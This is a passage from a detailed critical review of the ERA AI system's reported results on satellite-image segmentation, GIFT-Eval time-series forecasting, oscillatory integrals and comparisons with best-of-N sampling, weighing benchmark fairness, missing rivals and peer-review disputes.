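Pretraining is harder to rule out. Program 49, a U-Net with a standard EfficientNet-B4 encoder, scored 0.756 in the search, slightly below RE-Net's published result. If the two scores are comparable, a fairly ordinary network had nearly matched the best specialised design on the list before ERA made most of its refinements. But the scores may not be comparable, perhaps because ERA's images were easier, in which case the lead of Solutions 1 to 3 is uncertain too.

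A better comparison would retrain RE-Net and FURSformer on ERA's 1,680 images, using pretrained encoders and the same test-time augmentation where their designs allow it. It should also include a standard pretrained U-Net or SegFormer that an engineer has tuned for a day or two. This would show how much ERA adds to what a competent person could do with the same libraries.

### Where 0.82 stands

In the abstract of their September 2025 preprint, Aygün and colleagues describe ERA's software for this task as state of the art. Their evidence is that it beat five published scores, but they don't explain how they chose those papers. In the version published in May 2026, they moved the task to the supplement but kept the same five competitors and numbers. The comparison therefore can't show whether 0.82 was the best DLRSD result in 2025, and it includes no competitor from 2026.

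A high score on DLRSD is also weak evidence of how well the programs would perform on other kinds of images. The preprint gives software that detects deforestation from satellite images as an example of what scientists need. Such software has to compare images of the same place from different dates. DLRSD doesn't test whether programs can do this, or whether they can label images with pixels several metres wide, which many satellites produce and in which a car or a single tree may not be visible.

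The random split makes the task easier in another way. UC Merced's photographs are pieces of larger images, so neighbouring pieces of the same scene may be in both the training and test sets. A program could then do well partly because it had trained on the same type of roof in the same light. Training on some cities and testing on others would be a harder test, and closer to what someone mapping a new area needs.

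## Did ERA's time-series forecasts lead the field?

ERA had the best score on GIFT-Eval, a public forecasting benchmark, as the leaderboard stood on 18 May 2025. It led by about 1%, counting only forecasts that give a single number, and needed a separate search for nearly every test. Newer models soon joined the leaderboard, and Aygün and colleagues later dropped their claim that ERA's forecasting software was state of the art. In a second experiment, ERA wrote one small library for all the tests. The library came sixth without using a neural network, which arguably makes this the more interesting result.

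### GIFT-Eval and its score

A *time series* is a list of measurements in time order, such as a shop's daily sales. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) tests whether one method can forecast many kinds of data. It contains about 144,000 time series from seven domains: economics and finance, energy, healthcare, nature, sales, transport, and web and cloud computing. The interval between measurements ranges from ten seconds to a year. Red Hat Research Quarterly calls GIFT-Eval the field's de facto leaderboard.

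The benchmark has 97 *configurations*, each a combination of a dataset, a time interval and a forecast length. Counts of the datasets range from 23 in the paper by Aksu and colleagues to 28 in an announcement by Salesforce, their employer. Forecasts cover 6 to 900 steps. The last 10% of each dataset is for testing, and the stretch just before it, as long as one forecast, is for validation.

The score compares each method with a *seasonal naive forecast*, which simply repeats the last full cycle. For daily sales with a weekly pattern, it predicts that next Monday will be like last Monday. The *mean absolute scaled error* (MASE) is

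MASE = average error of the forecast / average error of the seasonal naive forecast on earlier data

GIFT-Eval then divides a method's MASE by the MASE of the seasonal naive forecast on the test data, so the seasonal naive forecast always scores 1, and lower scores are better.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales two years ago | 8 | 18 | 28 | 18 | |
| Sales last year | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 2, if predicted by repeating the year before |
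| Sales this year (test data) | 13 | 22 | 34 | 23 | |
| Seasonal naive forecast for this year | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 3 |
| A program's forecast for this year | 12 | 22 | 32 | 22 | 1 |

The program's MASE is 1/2, or 0.5, and the seasonal naive forecast's is 3/2, or 1.5. The program's relative score is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. The division by 2 cancels out with a single series, but when there are many, it stops those with large numbers from dominating the average.

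The overall score is the geometric mean of the 97 relative scores (the 97th root of their product), so halving the error on one configuration exactly offsets doubling it on another. Aksu and colleagues originally used a percentage error and a score for probabilistic forecasts. Salesforce later switched to MASE and the geometric mean, according to the code history of its *GIFT-Eval* leaderboard.

### A separate search for each configuration

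In the first experiment, ERA ran 92 searches of 300 programs each. The programs could use a wide range of Python libraries. To save computing time, Aygün and colleagues skipped the five largest configurations and used the naive baseline's scores for them.

Many of the winning programs used *gradient boosting*, which builds a long sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Others combined several forecasts or split a series into parts such as trend and season. These techniques are all standard, and the search's contribution was to choose and adjust them for each configuration.

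The table shows part of the May 2025 leaderboard with ERA's two entries added. *Pretrained* models were trained on a large collection of other series, and *fine-tuned* models were then trained further on each dataset.

| Place (of 32) | Method | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ERA, separate programs | Search for each configuration | 0.671 |
| 2 | TTM-R2, fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 0.679 |
| 3 | TimesFM 2.0 | Pretrained | 0.680 |
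| 4 | TabPFN-TS | Pretrained | 0.692 |
| 5 | Chronos-Bolt base | Pretrained | 0.725 |
| 6 | ERA, single library | One program with eight presets | 0.734 |
| 8 | PatchTST | Neural network trained on each dataset | 0.762 |
| 21 | Auto-ARIMA | Statistical | 0.964 |
| 26 | Seasonal naive | Statistical | 1.000 |

The five missing configurations probably made ERA's score worse. If each of them counted as 1, ERA averaged about 0.657 on the 92 it attempted. That figure is not directly comparable with the other methods' scores, which include the five largest configurations.

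ERA's 1.2% lead over TTM-R2 is too small to establish which method is better. If two equally good methods typically differed by 15% on any one configuration, in either direction, their averages over 97 independent configurations would typically differ by about 15%/√97, or 1.5%, by chance alone. The configurations here are not independent, because many use the same dataset with a different interval or forecast length. Aygün and colleagues do not give error bars for this comparison.

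ERA's lead over PatchTST is more convincing. Aksu and colleagues trained PatchTST separately on each dataset after an extensive search for good settings, and ERA's error was still 12% lower.

### One library for all 97 configurations

In the second experiment, Aygün and colleagues asked ERA for a single forecasting library that could use only three packages: numpy for arithmetic, pandas for tables and holidays for the dates of public holidays. ERA could not call an existing forecasting method, so it had to write its own.

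The resulting program fills in missing values with the median, then forecasts in five steps. Each step models what the previous steps left unexplained, and the forecast is the sum of all five outputs.

| Step | What the program calculates | Tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Level | The typical number of visitors on recent days | 100 |
| 2. Trend | Growth of 2 visitors a day, reduced by a damping factor of 0.9 | +1.8 |
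| 3. Seasonality | The average remaining difference on Mondays | +10 |
| 4. Calendar and holidays | The median remaining difference on public holidays | −30 |
| 5. Residual correction | The median of the latest remaining errors | +4 |
| Forecast | | 85.8 |

Damping keeps the program from extending a trend forever. In its usual form, the trend adds 1.8 visitors on the first day, 1.62 on the second and 1.46 on the third, and its total contribution never exceeds 18. The residual correction also fades as the forecast extends further ahead, because a recent error is of little use in predicting the distant future.

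The program can also take logarithms of the data before these steps. Adding logarithms multiplies the original values, so a holiday then lowers attendance by a percentage instead of a fixed number of visitors. This suits series that grow exponentially.

No single combination of steps works for both yearly economic data and ten-second server data, so the library has eight *presets*. It tries all eight on a dataset's validation data and uses the best one for the test. Aygün and colleagues print three of them:

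- One is just the seasonal naive forecast, which gives the library a safe choice when nothing more elaborate helps.
- Another takes logarithms and combines a level, a damped straight-line trend, a seasonal average and a residual correction.
- The third has no trend, but includes the hour, the day of the week, the month and public holidays in six countries (the United States, Germany, China, Britain, Canada and Australia).

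The third preset also lists the calendar step before the seasonal one. The order can matter because holidays often fall on Mondays. If the program calculates the Monday average first, a few quiet holidays pull it down, and the forecast for ordinary Mondays is too low.

The parts of this program are not new, although the final abstract calls it a "novel rule-based construction". Facebook's Prophet, a forecasting tool from 2017, also adds up a trend, seasonal patterns and holiday effects. The library's score is impressive, though. It had 24% less error than Auto-ARIMA, the best of the traditional statistical methods on the leaderboard, and slightly less error than PatchTST. It forecasts with averages, medians and simple trends that a person can read and check.

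### From 0.82 to 0.734

ERA did not find this library in one uninterrupted search.

| Stage | What changed | Score | Closest rival in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | | 0.82 | TFT, a neural network (0.822) |
| Later run | Ten presets, and advice to use the holidays package | 0.77 | TEMPO, a fine-tuned model (0.773) |
| Refinement with 500 more programs | Ten presets reduced to eight | 0.734 | Chronos-Bolt small (0.738) |

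The first search produced a library that performed at the level of an ordinary neural network. Performance improved in the second stage, after people allowed more presets and recommended the holidays package. Since both changes came in the same run, it's impossible to tell how much the advice about holidays contributed. It can't have helped everywhere, because a holiday flag is useless for yearly data. Two runs without the advice, one with the original number of presets and one with ten, would separate the effects.

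The three scores may not be strictly comparable either. The 0.734 is a test score, but the 0.77 seems to come from validation data, because Aygün and colleagues illustrate it with a plot of the search. They state in their methods section that the search used the validation portions and that the test data was reserved for the end. In the main text, though, they describe the search as improving the average over "the entire GIFT-Eval dataset", which could be taken to include the test data.

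The search for the library was slow compared with ERA's other tasks. Aygün and colleagues report that programs for GIFT-Eval took an average of 53.3 minutes each. If that average applies to the library, 1,000 programs took nearly 900 hours of computing, though on ordinary processors rather than graphics chips.

### Is a tuned program comparable with a pretrained model?

Many of the pretrained models on the leaderboard are foundation models that can forecast a new series without training on its dataset, which is called *zero-shot* forecasting. Each of ERA's separate programs, by contrast, was chosen for a particular configuration as the best of 300 attempts.

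TTM-R2's two entries on the leaderboard show how much such tuning can help. Its error was 0.915 without further training and 0.679 after fine-tuning on each dataset, which is 26% lower. A tuned program's narrow win over a zero-shot model therefore doesn't show that the program is the better forecasting method in general.

ERA's approach was still within the rules, because Salesforce designed GIFT-Eval for both kinds of method and supplies training data for each dataset. The fairest comparison for ERA's separate programs is with other methods that adapt to each dataset, such as fine-tuned TTM-R2 and PatchTST, and ERA beat both.

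Some pretrained models also had an unfair advantage. Aksu and colleagues warn that the training collections of TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai partly overlap with the benchmark's data. A model trained on part of a test series may reproduce memorized values instead of forecasting them. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) argue in *TS-Arena* that such overlaps make it increasingly difficult to evaluate foundation models on historical data, so their platform collects forecasts before the outcomes are known. ERA did not train a model on any such collection, although Gemini's training data may have included information about some of these public datasets and the methods that work well on them.

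The choice depends on what the user needs to forecast. Someone with thousands of unfamiliar series would want a model that works immediately, but an electricity company that forecasts the same demand every day for years could easily justify a search of 300 programs.

The single library falls between these two cases. It only has to try eight presets on a new dataset, which is quick. But ERA chose those presets by their average score on GIFT-Eval's datasets, so the score of 0.734 does not show how well they would work on other datasets. A simple test would be to run the library on a different benchmark without changing the presets.

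### The dispute over the frozen leaderboard

The September 2025 preprint described ERA's time-series software as state of the art based on a four-month-old snapshot of a leaderboard. In the *Peer Review File*, Referee 1 objects that this snapshot left out several strong newer methods, including TiRex, Toto and TimeCopilot. Papers on TiRex and Toto had appeared in the same month as the snapshot. TimeCopilot's omission is particularly relevant because, like ERA, it uses an AI agent. The referee concludes that "the abstract falsely states" that ERA's result is the new state of the art.

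Referee 1 also criticises the lack of probabilistic forecasts. A power company needs to know how high demand might go as well as its most likely value. The usual measure is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which can be written as

CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ · average of |X − X′|

where y is the actual value, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast's range of possible values. The first term penalises forecasts far from the truth, and the second gives credit for admitting uncertainty. If the actual value is 100, a forecast that gives equal chances to 90 and 110 scores 10 − 5, or 5. A forecast of exactly 110 scores 10. ERA can write programs that forecast ranges, as it did for COVID-19 hospital admissions, but the final paper still reports only MASE for GIFT-Eval.

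Aygün and colleagues kept the old snapshot because, they say, the benchmark's rules and scoring changed substantially after their experiments, so comparing ERA with methods developed under the new rules would be unsound. They chose not to submit ERA to the live leaderboard for the same reason.

The final abstract no longer calls the forecasting software state of the art, and the main text says only that ERA beat the leaderboard of 18 May 2025. The abstract's new phrase, "rule-based construction", refers to the single library, not to the separate programs that came first. These changes address the referee's main complaint about accuracy, but they don't show how ERA compares with the missing methods. The leaderboard snapshot was also a year and a day old when *Nature* published the paper.

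### Did the rule changes make comparison impossible?

The update log in Salesforce AI Research's *GIFT-EVAL* lists three relevant changes in 2025.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 July | Corrected scores for the naive and seasonal naive forecasts |
| 5 August | A column for test-data leakage, and an "agentic" category for systems that use agents or language models |
| 25 August | A "zero-shot" label for models that used neither the test data nor the benchmark's training data |

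The July correction affects every number on the leaderboard, because GIFT-Eval divides each method's error by that of the seasonal naive forecast. If the correction lowered the seasonal naive forecast's average error by 10%, for example, ERA's 0.671 would become 0.671/0.9, or about 0.746, even though its forecasts hadn't changed. Comparing the old 0.671 with a score from 2026 could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about whether ERA is still ahead.

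But ERA's scores are easy to convert to the new baseline. Because the overall score is a geometric mean, changing the baseline multiplies every method's score by the same factor, so it can't change the order of the methods being compared with the baseline. Salesforce AI Research reports that most rankings stayed the same and only a few near the bottom moved. Dividing the new score of a model whose forecasts did not change, such as PatchTST, by its old score gives the factor. Multiplying 0.734 by that factor would put the single library on the new scale, provided the test data are the same. Converting the 0.671 takes slightly more care because five of its 97 entries are baseline scores.

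The August changes mostly affect how the leaderboard labels and filters its entries. ERA's programs would not qualify as zero-shot, but they could be listed in another category. Training on the benchmark's own training data does not count as leakage. The changes were a reasonable basis for keeping the original comparison, but they did not justify leaving out a second one with newer methods.

### The leaders since May 2025

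Several developers have since claimed first place, each in a different category.

- Salesforce claimed the best MASE for its Moirai 2.0 among models without test-data leakage.
- TimeCopilot's *First-Place Results on the GIFT-Eval Benchmark* claims the best CRPS among open-source entries, for less than $30 of computing. The entry combines several foundation models.
- Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) report that Timer-S1 had the best MASE and CRPS of any pretrained model.
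- IBM Research claims first place for two models. FlowState-r1.1 led in point forecasts among zero-shot models with reproducible results and no leakage, and PatchTST-FM-r1 led in probabilistic forecasts among reproducible, non-agentic models without leakage.

These claims come from different times and exclude different competitors, so they can't be combined into a single ranking, but they do show that the field kept changing. Aygün and colleagues put the rate of new submissions at about four a month, which would mean nearly 50 new entries between their snapshot and the paper's publication. To still lead at publication, ERA would have needed to outperform all of them with programs written by a 2025 model, and there is no evidence that it did.

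Outsiders can check some of the newer results. In *Time-Series LLMs, Explained with t0-alpha*, Moran (2026) used the public weights of a small model released in June 2026 to examine it step by step. ERA's best programs are also public, so someone could run the single library on the current version of GIFT-Eval and submit the result. Entering it in a live contest such as TS-Arena would be a stronger test, because neither the library's presets nor any rival's training data could include the answers.

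## Can ERA's program compute integrals that the standard routine gets wrong?

ERA's program can compute most of these integrals, at least roughly. It came within 3% of the right answer on 17 of 19 difficult integrals that the search had not used. The standard Python routine got all 19 wrong, but Aygün and colleagues had chosen them for that reason. They did not test any routine designed for this kind of integral, including one from 1983 that works in nearly the same way as ERA's program.

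### How a computer integrates a function

The *definite integral* of a function is the area between its graph and the horizontal axis, with any area below the axis counted as negative. Algebra gives an exact formula for some integrals. For the rest, a computer estimates the area from the function's values at a limited number of points:

integral ≈ w₁·f(x₁) + w₂·f(x₂) + … + wₙ·f(xₙ)

*Gaussian quadrature* is a family of rules for choosing the points x and weights w so that a few points give an accurate answer for smooth functions.

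Python programmers usually compute integrals with SciPy's quad() function, which uses a technique from the Fortran library QUADPACK, according to SciPy's documentation. quad() makes two estimates of the integral, one with more points than the other, and uses the difference between them to estimate its error. If the error is too large, it splits the range and works on the piece with the largest error. By default, it stops when the estimated error is down to about 0.000000015 or when it has 50 pieces.

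According to pydocs' *scipy.integrate._quadpack_py.quad*, quad() transforms an infinite range to the range from 0 to 1 before integrating. For an integral from 0 to infinity, it uses the substitution t = 1/(1 + x), which maps x = 0 to t = 1 and everything beyond x = 99 to values of t below 0.01.

The squeezing is harmless if the function has almost vanished by x = 99. But sin(x)/x has infinitely many waves beyond that point, and its integral depends on how their positive and negative areas cancel. Near t = 0, many waves fall between neighboring sample points. The two estimates can then be wrong by similar amounts, so the reported error, which is based on their difference, is too small.

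### The 38 integrals

Aygün and colleagues took their test cases from Gradshteyn and Ryzhik's large table of integrals with known formulas. Gemini converted the printed formulas into SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and assigned random values, mostly between 0 and 5, to parameters such as a and b. People then checked the results by hand, which limited the size of the test set.

They kept an integral if it met two conditions:

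- quad()'s answer differed from the true value by more than quad()'s own error estimate.
- That error estimate was no more than 2% of the answer.

The resulting list had 38 oscillating integrals with an infinite upper limit. A random half guided the search, and the other half was the final test.

The search half and the held-out half overlap slightly. The integral of (cos(a) − cos(anx)) · sin(mx)/x appears in both, as number 478.036 in the search half and 505.023 in the held-out half. The parameters may differ, but the formula is the same. Another pair differs only in that one integral has cos²(2x) where the other has sin²(2x). Some overlap is natural because the cases come from neighbouring pages of one book. The repeated formula hardly changes the result, since ERA's program solved either 16 or 17 of the remaining 18 integrals.

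Two of the held-out integrals have a stranger problem, because they don't converge in the ordinary sense. One is the integral of x·cos(ax²)·cos(2bx). Integrating by parts up to a finite limit R gives

sin(aR²)·cos(2bR)/(2a) + (b/a) · (integral of sin(ax²)·sin(2bx) from 0 to R)

As R grows, the second part converges, but the first keeps swinging between positive and negative values. The integral of x·sin(2bx)·cos(ax²) behaves the same way. Reference books can still give such integrals a value, in effect by averaging out the swings. That convention is legitimate, but quad() isn't designed to follow it, so its failure on these two integrals is weak evidence about its quality. The two integrals also don't fit the description of the test set as free of pathologies other than oscillation.

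### A score that barely rewards precision

For each integral, the score was

score = −log(1 + |response − answer| / |answer|)

A perfect response scores 0. With natural logarithms, the penalty grows slowly as the error gets larger:

| Error as a share of the true value | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | −0.000001 |
| 0.1% | −0.001 |
| 3% | −0.03 |
| 100% | −0.69 |
| 100,000% | −6.91 |

The logarithm keeps one absurd answer from dominating the search, as Aygün and colleagues intended. As a side effect, reducing an error from 0.1% to 0.0001% gains only 0.001 points, even though the answer becomes a thousand times more accurate. Fixing one badly wrong integral gains hundreds of times as much. The score therefore strongly rewarded getting every answer roughly right, with almost no reward for getting the later digits right. The default settings of quad() call for about eight correct digits.

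### Cutting the range into pieces

The winning program divides the infinite range into finite pieces, which can get longer further out, and calls quad() on each one. quad() works well on these finite pieces. Adding up their areas gives the integral, but for an oscillating function the sum approaches its final value very slowly.

For example, the integral of sin(x)/x from 0 to infinity is π/2, or 1.5708. If the cuts are at π, 2π, 3π and so on, each piece contains half a wave. The first five areas are 1.8519, −0.4338, 0.2566, −0.1826 and 0.1418, and the running totals alternate between above and below the true value.

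*Euler's transformation* averages consecutive totals. Since one total is too high and the next too low, their average is usually closer to the integral than either. The averages are also too high and too low in turn, so the program can average them again.

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running totals | 1.8519 | 1.4182 | 1.6748 | 1.4922 | 1.6340 |
| First averages | 1.6350 | 1.5465 | 1.5835 | 1.5631 | |
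| Second averages | 1.5908 | 1.5650 | 1.5733 | | |
| Third averages | 1.5779 | 1.5691 | | | |
| Fourth average | 1.5735 | | | | |

The fifth running total is off by 4%, while the final average is off by less than 0.2%. Without averaging, it would take nearly 120 pieces to reach the same accuracy. The averaging requires no further values of the function, because the final average is a weighted sum of the five totals, with weights of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16.

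The method depends on the areas alternating in sign. If the cuts fall in the wrong places, several positive areas may come in a row, and averaging the totals helps much less. Averaging can also give a value to a sum that doesn't converge. Totals of 1, 0, 1, 0 average to ½ at every step, so ERA's program might match the book's values for the two integrals that don't converge.

The language model used Euler's transformation, a centuries-old method, almost immediately. According to the labels on the search plot, program 7 already adjusted the pieces so that their areas would alternate. Hundreds of later programs refined details or took detours. Program 161 used the tangent function to turn the infinite range into a finite one, and programs 411 and 478 improved on earlier versions by removing troublesome transformations. The large jump at program 687 came with stronger attempts at using quad()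 and a better rule for when to stop averaging.

### What 17 out of 19 means

The final program was accurate to within 3% on 17 of the 19 held-out integrals. It was also off by more than 3% on at least one of the 19 integrals used to select it. Its total score on those was −0.851, and it would have been −0.56 or better if every answer had been within 3%. The similar performance on both halves suggests that the program did not simply fit the integrals used in the search.

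The comparison with quad() uses different standards, though. ERA's program counts as right if it is within 3%, while quad() counts as wrong if it misses by more than its own error estimate, which may be far below 3%. In an extreme case, quad() could be off by 0.1% and count as a failure because it reported an error of 0.01%, while ERA's program could be off by 2% and count as a success.

This could easily have happened for some of the 19. The integrand sin³(a²x²)/x², for instance, shrinks quickly as x grows, so even a poor treatment of the distant waves would cause limited error. Aygün and colleagues don't say how many of quad()'s answers were within 3%, which would be the natural number to compare with the 17.

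### When quad() reports a small error by mistake

ERA's program calls quad() first and uses its new method only if quad() reports a large error, returns a non-finite value, or crashes. Aygün and colleagues conclude from this design that the program is as accurate as quad() on easier integrals and could reasonably replace it.

At first sight, this rule seems inconsistent with the result, because every integral in the test set is one where quad() gave a wrong answer but reported an error of at most 2%. If the program accepted those answers, it would repeat quad()'s mistakes.

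One likely explanation is that the program treats much smaller error estimates as "large". An estimated error of 1% is more than 600,000 times quad()'s default target, so it is a clear warning that the calculation did not converge. The program may also call quad() with different settings from those used to build the test set. The labels on the search plot include changes to the tolerances and to the limit on the number of pieces, and either could produce a better answer or a more accurate error estimate.

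The rule can't help when quad() is badly wrong and reports almost no error. Suppose a function is practically zero except for a narrow peak around x = 1,000. None of quad()'s first sample points falls near the peak, so both of its estimates are zero, and so is their difference. quad() returns zero with an estimated error of zero, and ERA's program would accept it. Aygün and colleagues mention missed features as one of quad()'s weaknesses, but the test set contains only oscillating functions, so the search didn't favor programs that handle this weakness.

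The program can also make the opposite mistake. Sometimes quad() gives a good answer but overestimates its error, and the program would then replace that answer with the new method's result, which may be worse. Running both routines on a few hundred ordinary integrals would show how often this happens. The claim about replacing quad() is based on the program's design, without such a test.

### The missing rivals

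Aygün and colleagues describe ERA's software for integrals as state of the art in the abstract of their 2025 preprint, but they compare it only with a plain call to quad(), a general-purpose routine, on problems selected because quad() fails on them. They acknowledge that standard techniques exist for such problems but don't compare ERA's program with any of them.

The closest rival is in QUADPACK itself. Its routine QAWF handles *Fourier integrals*, in which a sine or cosine wave multiplies another function. The letters come from the library's naming scheme, which Rust Digger reproduces: quadrature, adaptive, weight function, Fourier. NuMFor (2025), a Fortran library with its own version of QAWF, documents the procedure. For a wave with frequency ω, it cuts the range into pieces of length

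c = (2·⌊|ω|⌋ + 1) · π/|ω|

where ⌊|ω|⌋ is |ω| rounded down. Each piece then contains an odd number of half-waves, which makes successive areas tend to alternate in sign, just as Euler's transformation requires. In NuMFor's example, the integral of cos(πx/2)/√x from 0 to infinity, the pieces are 6 units long and contain three half-waves each. The true answer is 1 and the routine returns 0.9999999999321.

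The remaining step is also familiar. IMSL's *int_fcn_fourier*, a commercial routine based on QAWF, integrates the finite pieces and then extrapolates to the limit. According to its documentation, the method comes from Piessens and colleagues in 1983. The routine may use a different extrapolation formula from Euler's, but it follows the same plan as ERA's program. NAG's *Module 11.2* also handles this type of integral. Python users can access QAWF without another library, through the optional `weight` argument of `quad()`.

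QAWF requires more work from the user, who has to separate out the wave and supply its frequency. Many of the 38 integrals allow this after some algebra. The product sin(ax)·cos(bx) is half the sum of two sine waves, with frequencies a + b and a − b, so two calls to QAWF would be enough. For sin(x²), the substitution u = x² gives sin(u)/(2√u), which has the form QAWF needs. But one of the held-out integrals has a mixture of sin²(x) and cos²(x) in its denominator and doesn't reduce to a few simple waves. ERA's program is more convenient because it accepts any of these functions as they stand.

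The quadosc function in mpmath, another Python library, is more flexible than QAWF because the user can supply a frequency, a period or a formula for the points where the function crosses zero. quadosc integrates from one crossing to the next and extrapolates the sum. It can handle sin(x²) directly if the user gives the crossings as √(nπ).

*Double-exponential* methods change the variable so that the sample points crowd together extremely fast towards the ends of the range. SciPy has such a routine, tanhsinh, which ulab, a numerical library for small devices, also provides. The ordinary version suits functions with singularities at an endpoint, but would probably fail on an endless oscillation. The variant that Ooura and Mori developed for Fourier integrals in the 1990s would be a much stronger competitor, because its sample points move ever closer to the zeros of the wave, so the distant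 part of the range contributes almost nothing to the sum.

None of the referees in the *Peer Review File* asked for a comparison with such routines. Referee 1 calls this task the only one of the six that approaches scientific inference, "albeit in a computational sense". That seems generous, since the program estimates numbers with known techniques and doesn't derive any formulas (the ERA team did derive formulas in later work on cosmic strings).

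In the Fortran forum thread *AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, one programmer wanted to verify the QUADPACK results and try other Fortran libraries on the same integrals. Another wondered how the new program would behave outside its training set.

A fair test would take little work, because all 38 formulas and their answers are known. It should apply the same standard of accuracy to every routine, perhaps both within 3% and to eight digits. It should also have two rounds, one where the user may supply a frequency or a list of zeros and one where every routine is given only the function. ERA's program would have its best chance in the second round, while QAWF and quadosc would probably be more precise in the first. The integrals should come from a different book, or at least exclude those that quad() has already failed, so that quad() could outperform the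 other routines on some of them.

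## How much of the result comes from the search itself?

The search accounts for part of ERA's success, but nobody has published a measurement of how much its particular rule for choosing programs contributes. With the same language model, ERA beat best-of-N in nine of ten published comparisons. On the single-cell task the gains were small, and switching models could change the score by more than adding the search did.

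A high score can have four causes. The language model may have learned a good method in training. Many attempts help, because the best of many programs is better than a typical one. The search rule determines which earlier program the model works from, so that one improvement can build on another. People also supply the task, the scoring code and the hints.

Comparing ERA with a single answer from the model mixes the effect of many attempts with the effect of the search. Comparing it with best-of-N isolates the effect of the search, because best-of-N also makes many attempts but never shows the model an earlier program. Extra independent attempts bring diminishing returns. If their scores followed a normal distribution, the best of 128 would average 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 only 3.2. A search can do better than this if rewriting a good program gives better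 results than starting again.

### The Kaggle benchmark

ERA's developers first compared these approaches on 16 of Kaggle's 2023 Playground competitions, which are practice contests. Programs use fairly simple tables of data to predict such things as Californian house prices, wine quality or the age of crabs. Thousands of people have entered these competitions, so a program's percentile on the public leaderboard shows how it compares with human competitors. The benchmark score is the average percentile over the 16 competitions.

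Aygün and colleagues report that ERA substantially beat a single answer, the best of 1,000 answers and AIDE, an earlier system that also combines a language model with tree search. They attribute the lead over AIDE to ERA's varied tree of candidates, which lets it return to an earlier candidate when further rewriting stops helping. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing this ability from ERA.

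The comparison also favours ERA because its developers designed it on this benchmark. According to their replies in the *Peer Review File*, some of them spent about six months improving the system's scores on Kaggle competitions. They tried several designs, kept the best one and tuned the exploration constant on the same benchmark. The 16 competitions therefore served as validation data for the search algorithm. Best-of-1,000 has almost nothing to tune, and there is no sign that AIDE's design got a similar six months of work. The scientific tasks are better evidence in this respect because the developers applied the finished design to them without major changes.

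The error bars in the results chart show how much the percentile differs between competitions, not between repeated runs, so they don't measure how often ERA would win if someone ran everything again.

Referee 1 called the single answer and the best of 1,000 answers weak baselines, called AIDE outdated, and named three newer systems as stronger rivals: Agent K, MLZero and AutoKaggle. The ERA team replied that AutoKaggle's and MLZero's results were weaker than ERA's, although AutoKaggle uses a different score. They conceded that Agent K was much more impressive, with results similar to their own, but considered a detailed comparison beyond the paper's scope. The published version cites Agent K for "more impressive performance" and does not compare scores. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that ERA beats repeated sampling on small prediction problems, but not the claim that it was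 the best system for them.

### ERA against best-of-N

Referee 5 asked for a comparison with best-of-N at equal cost on the scientific tasks, arguing that if ERA did only marginally better, there would be little reason to use a more complicated system. In April 2026 the ERA team added this comparison for single-cell integration and flu forecasting. Their letter to the referees gave results for two Gemini models, and they added results for three other models before publication in May. The peer review file contains no referee reports on this comparison.

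| Model | Single-cell, best-of-N | Single-cell, ERA | Difference | Flu error, best-of-N | Flu error, ERA | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.6306 | 0.6552 | +0.0246 | 106.55 | 93.07 | 13% |
| Mistral Medium | 0.6129 | 0.6332 | +0.0203 | 95.73 | 87.98 | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6502 | 0.6575 | +0.0073 | 85.03 | 84.56 | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 0.6740 | 0.6671 | −0.0069 | 78.04 | 74.55 | 4% |
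| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6461 | 0.6641 | +0.0180 | 92.39 | 72.70 | 21% |

Each number is the best of three runs. Aygün and colleagues put the typical variation between runs at about 0.01 for the single-cell task. If that is the standard deviation of one run, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.011 between two best-of-three results. ERA's gains are about twice that gap with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Medium, and 1.7 times that gap with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The differences for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 are well within what chance could produce, and GPT-5's results varied much more between runs than those of the other models.

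The five models together are better evidence than any one of them. ERA's average gain across them is 0.013, while chance would typically produce an average of about 0.005 in either direction, so ERA probably has a real advantage of about 2% on this task. This calculation assumes that ERA and best-of-N vary equally from run to run. If ERA varies more, which is likely because a search's early choices affect everything after them, taking the best of three runs helps ERA more than best-of-N. In the extreme case, a standard deviation of 0.01 for ERA and zero for best-of-N would add 0.008 to ERA's apparent lead.

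In an earlier reply, the ERA team gives a larger figure for run-to-run variation, around 5%. On a score of 0.65 that would be about 0.03, more than any single-cell difference in the table. The 5% seems to describe repeated searches scored on the six benchmark datasets, so it may not apply to these validation scores. It still suggests that a 2% gain in validation could easily disappear when a program is run on new data.

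None of the scores in the table come from those six datasets. Aygün and colleagues note that significant improvements in integration can accompany small changes in the validation score, so 2% may matter more than it appears to. Running the ten finished single-cell programs on the benchmark datasets would settle this, and would take far less computation than finding them did.

The result is clearer for flu, where the typical variation is around 1 point. ERA reduced the error by 3 to 20 points with four of the five models, but by only half a point with Claude Sonnet 4.6, again the exception.

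### 128 programs or 1,000?

The paper is inconsistent about how many programs each side produced. The table's caption gives best-of-N as the best of 1,000, and the main text also mentions 1,000 attempts, but the methods section describes "N=128 ERA search nodes".

The most natural reading is that both numbers are right and ERA had 128 programs against 1,000 for best-of-N. This fits all three statements and the remark in the methods that ERA explores the possible solutions more efficiently. If so, best-of-N lost nine times out of ten despite having nearly eight times as many attempts. At the eight minutes per program that Aygün and colleagues report for the single-cell task, 128 programs take about 17 hours of computing and 1,000 take about 133.

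However, N usually stands for the number of samples in best-of-N, so the methods section might mean that both methods had 128 samples. They would then have used roughly equal resources, since grading takes the same time for either, and ERA's advantage would be less impressive. Neither the paper nor the referees' file rules this out.

In either case, the table may understate what a full search adds, because ERA's normal searches for this task had 500 programs and the best search made its key improvement only at program 429.

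### Stronger models and the value of search

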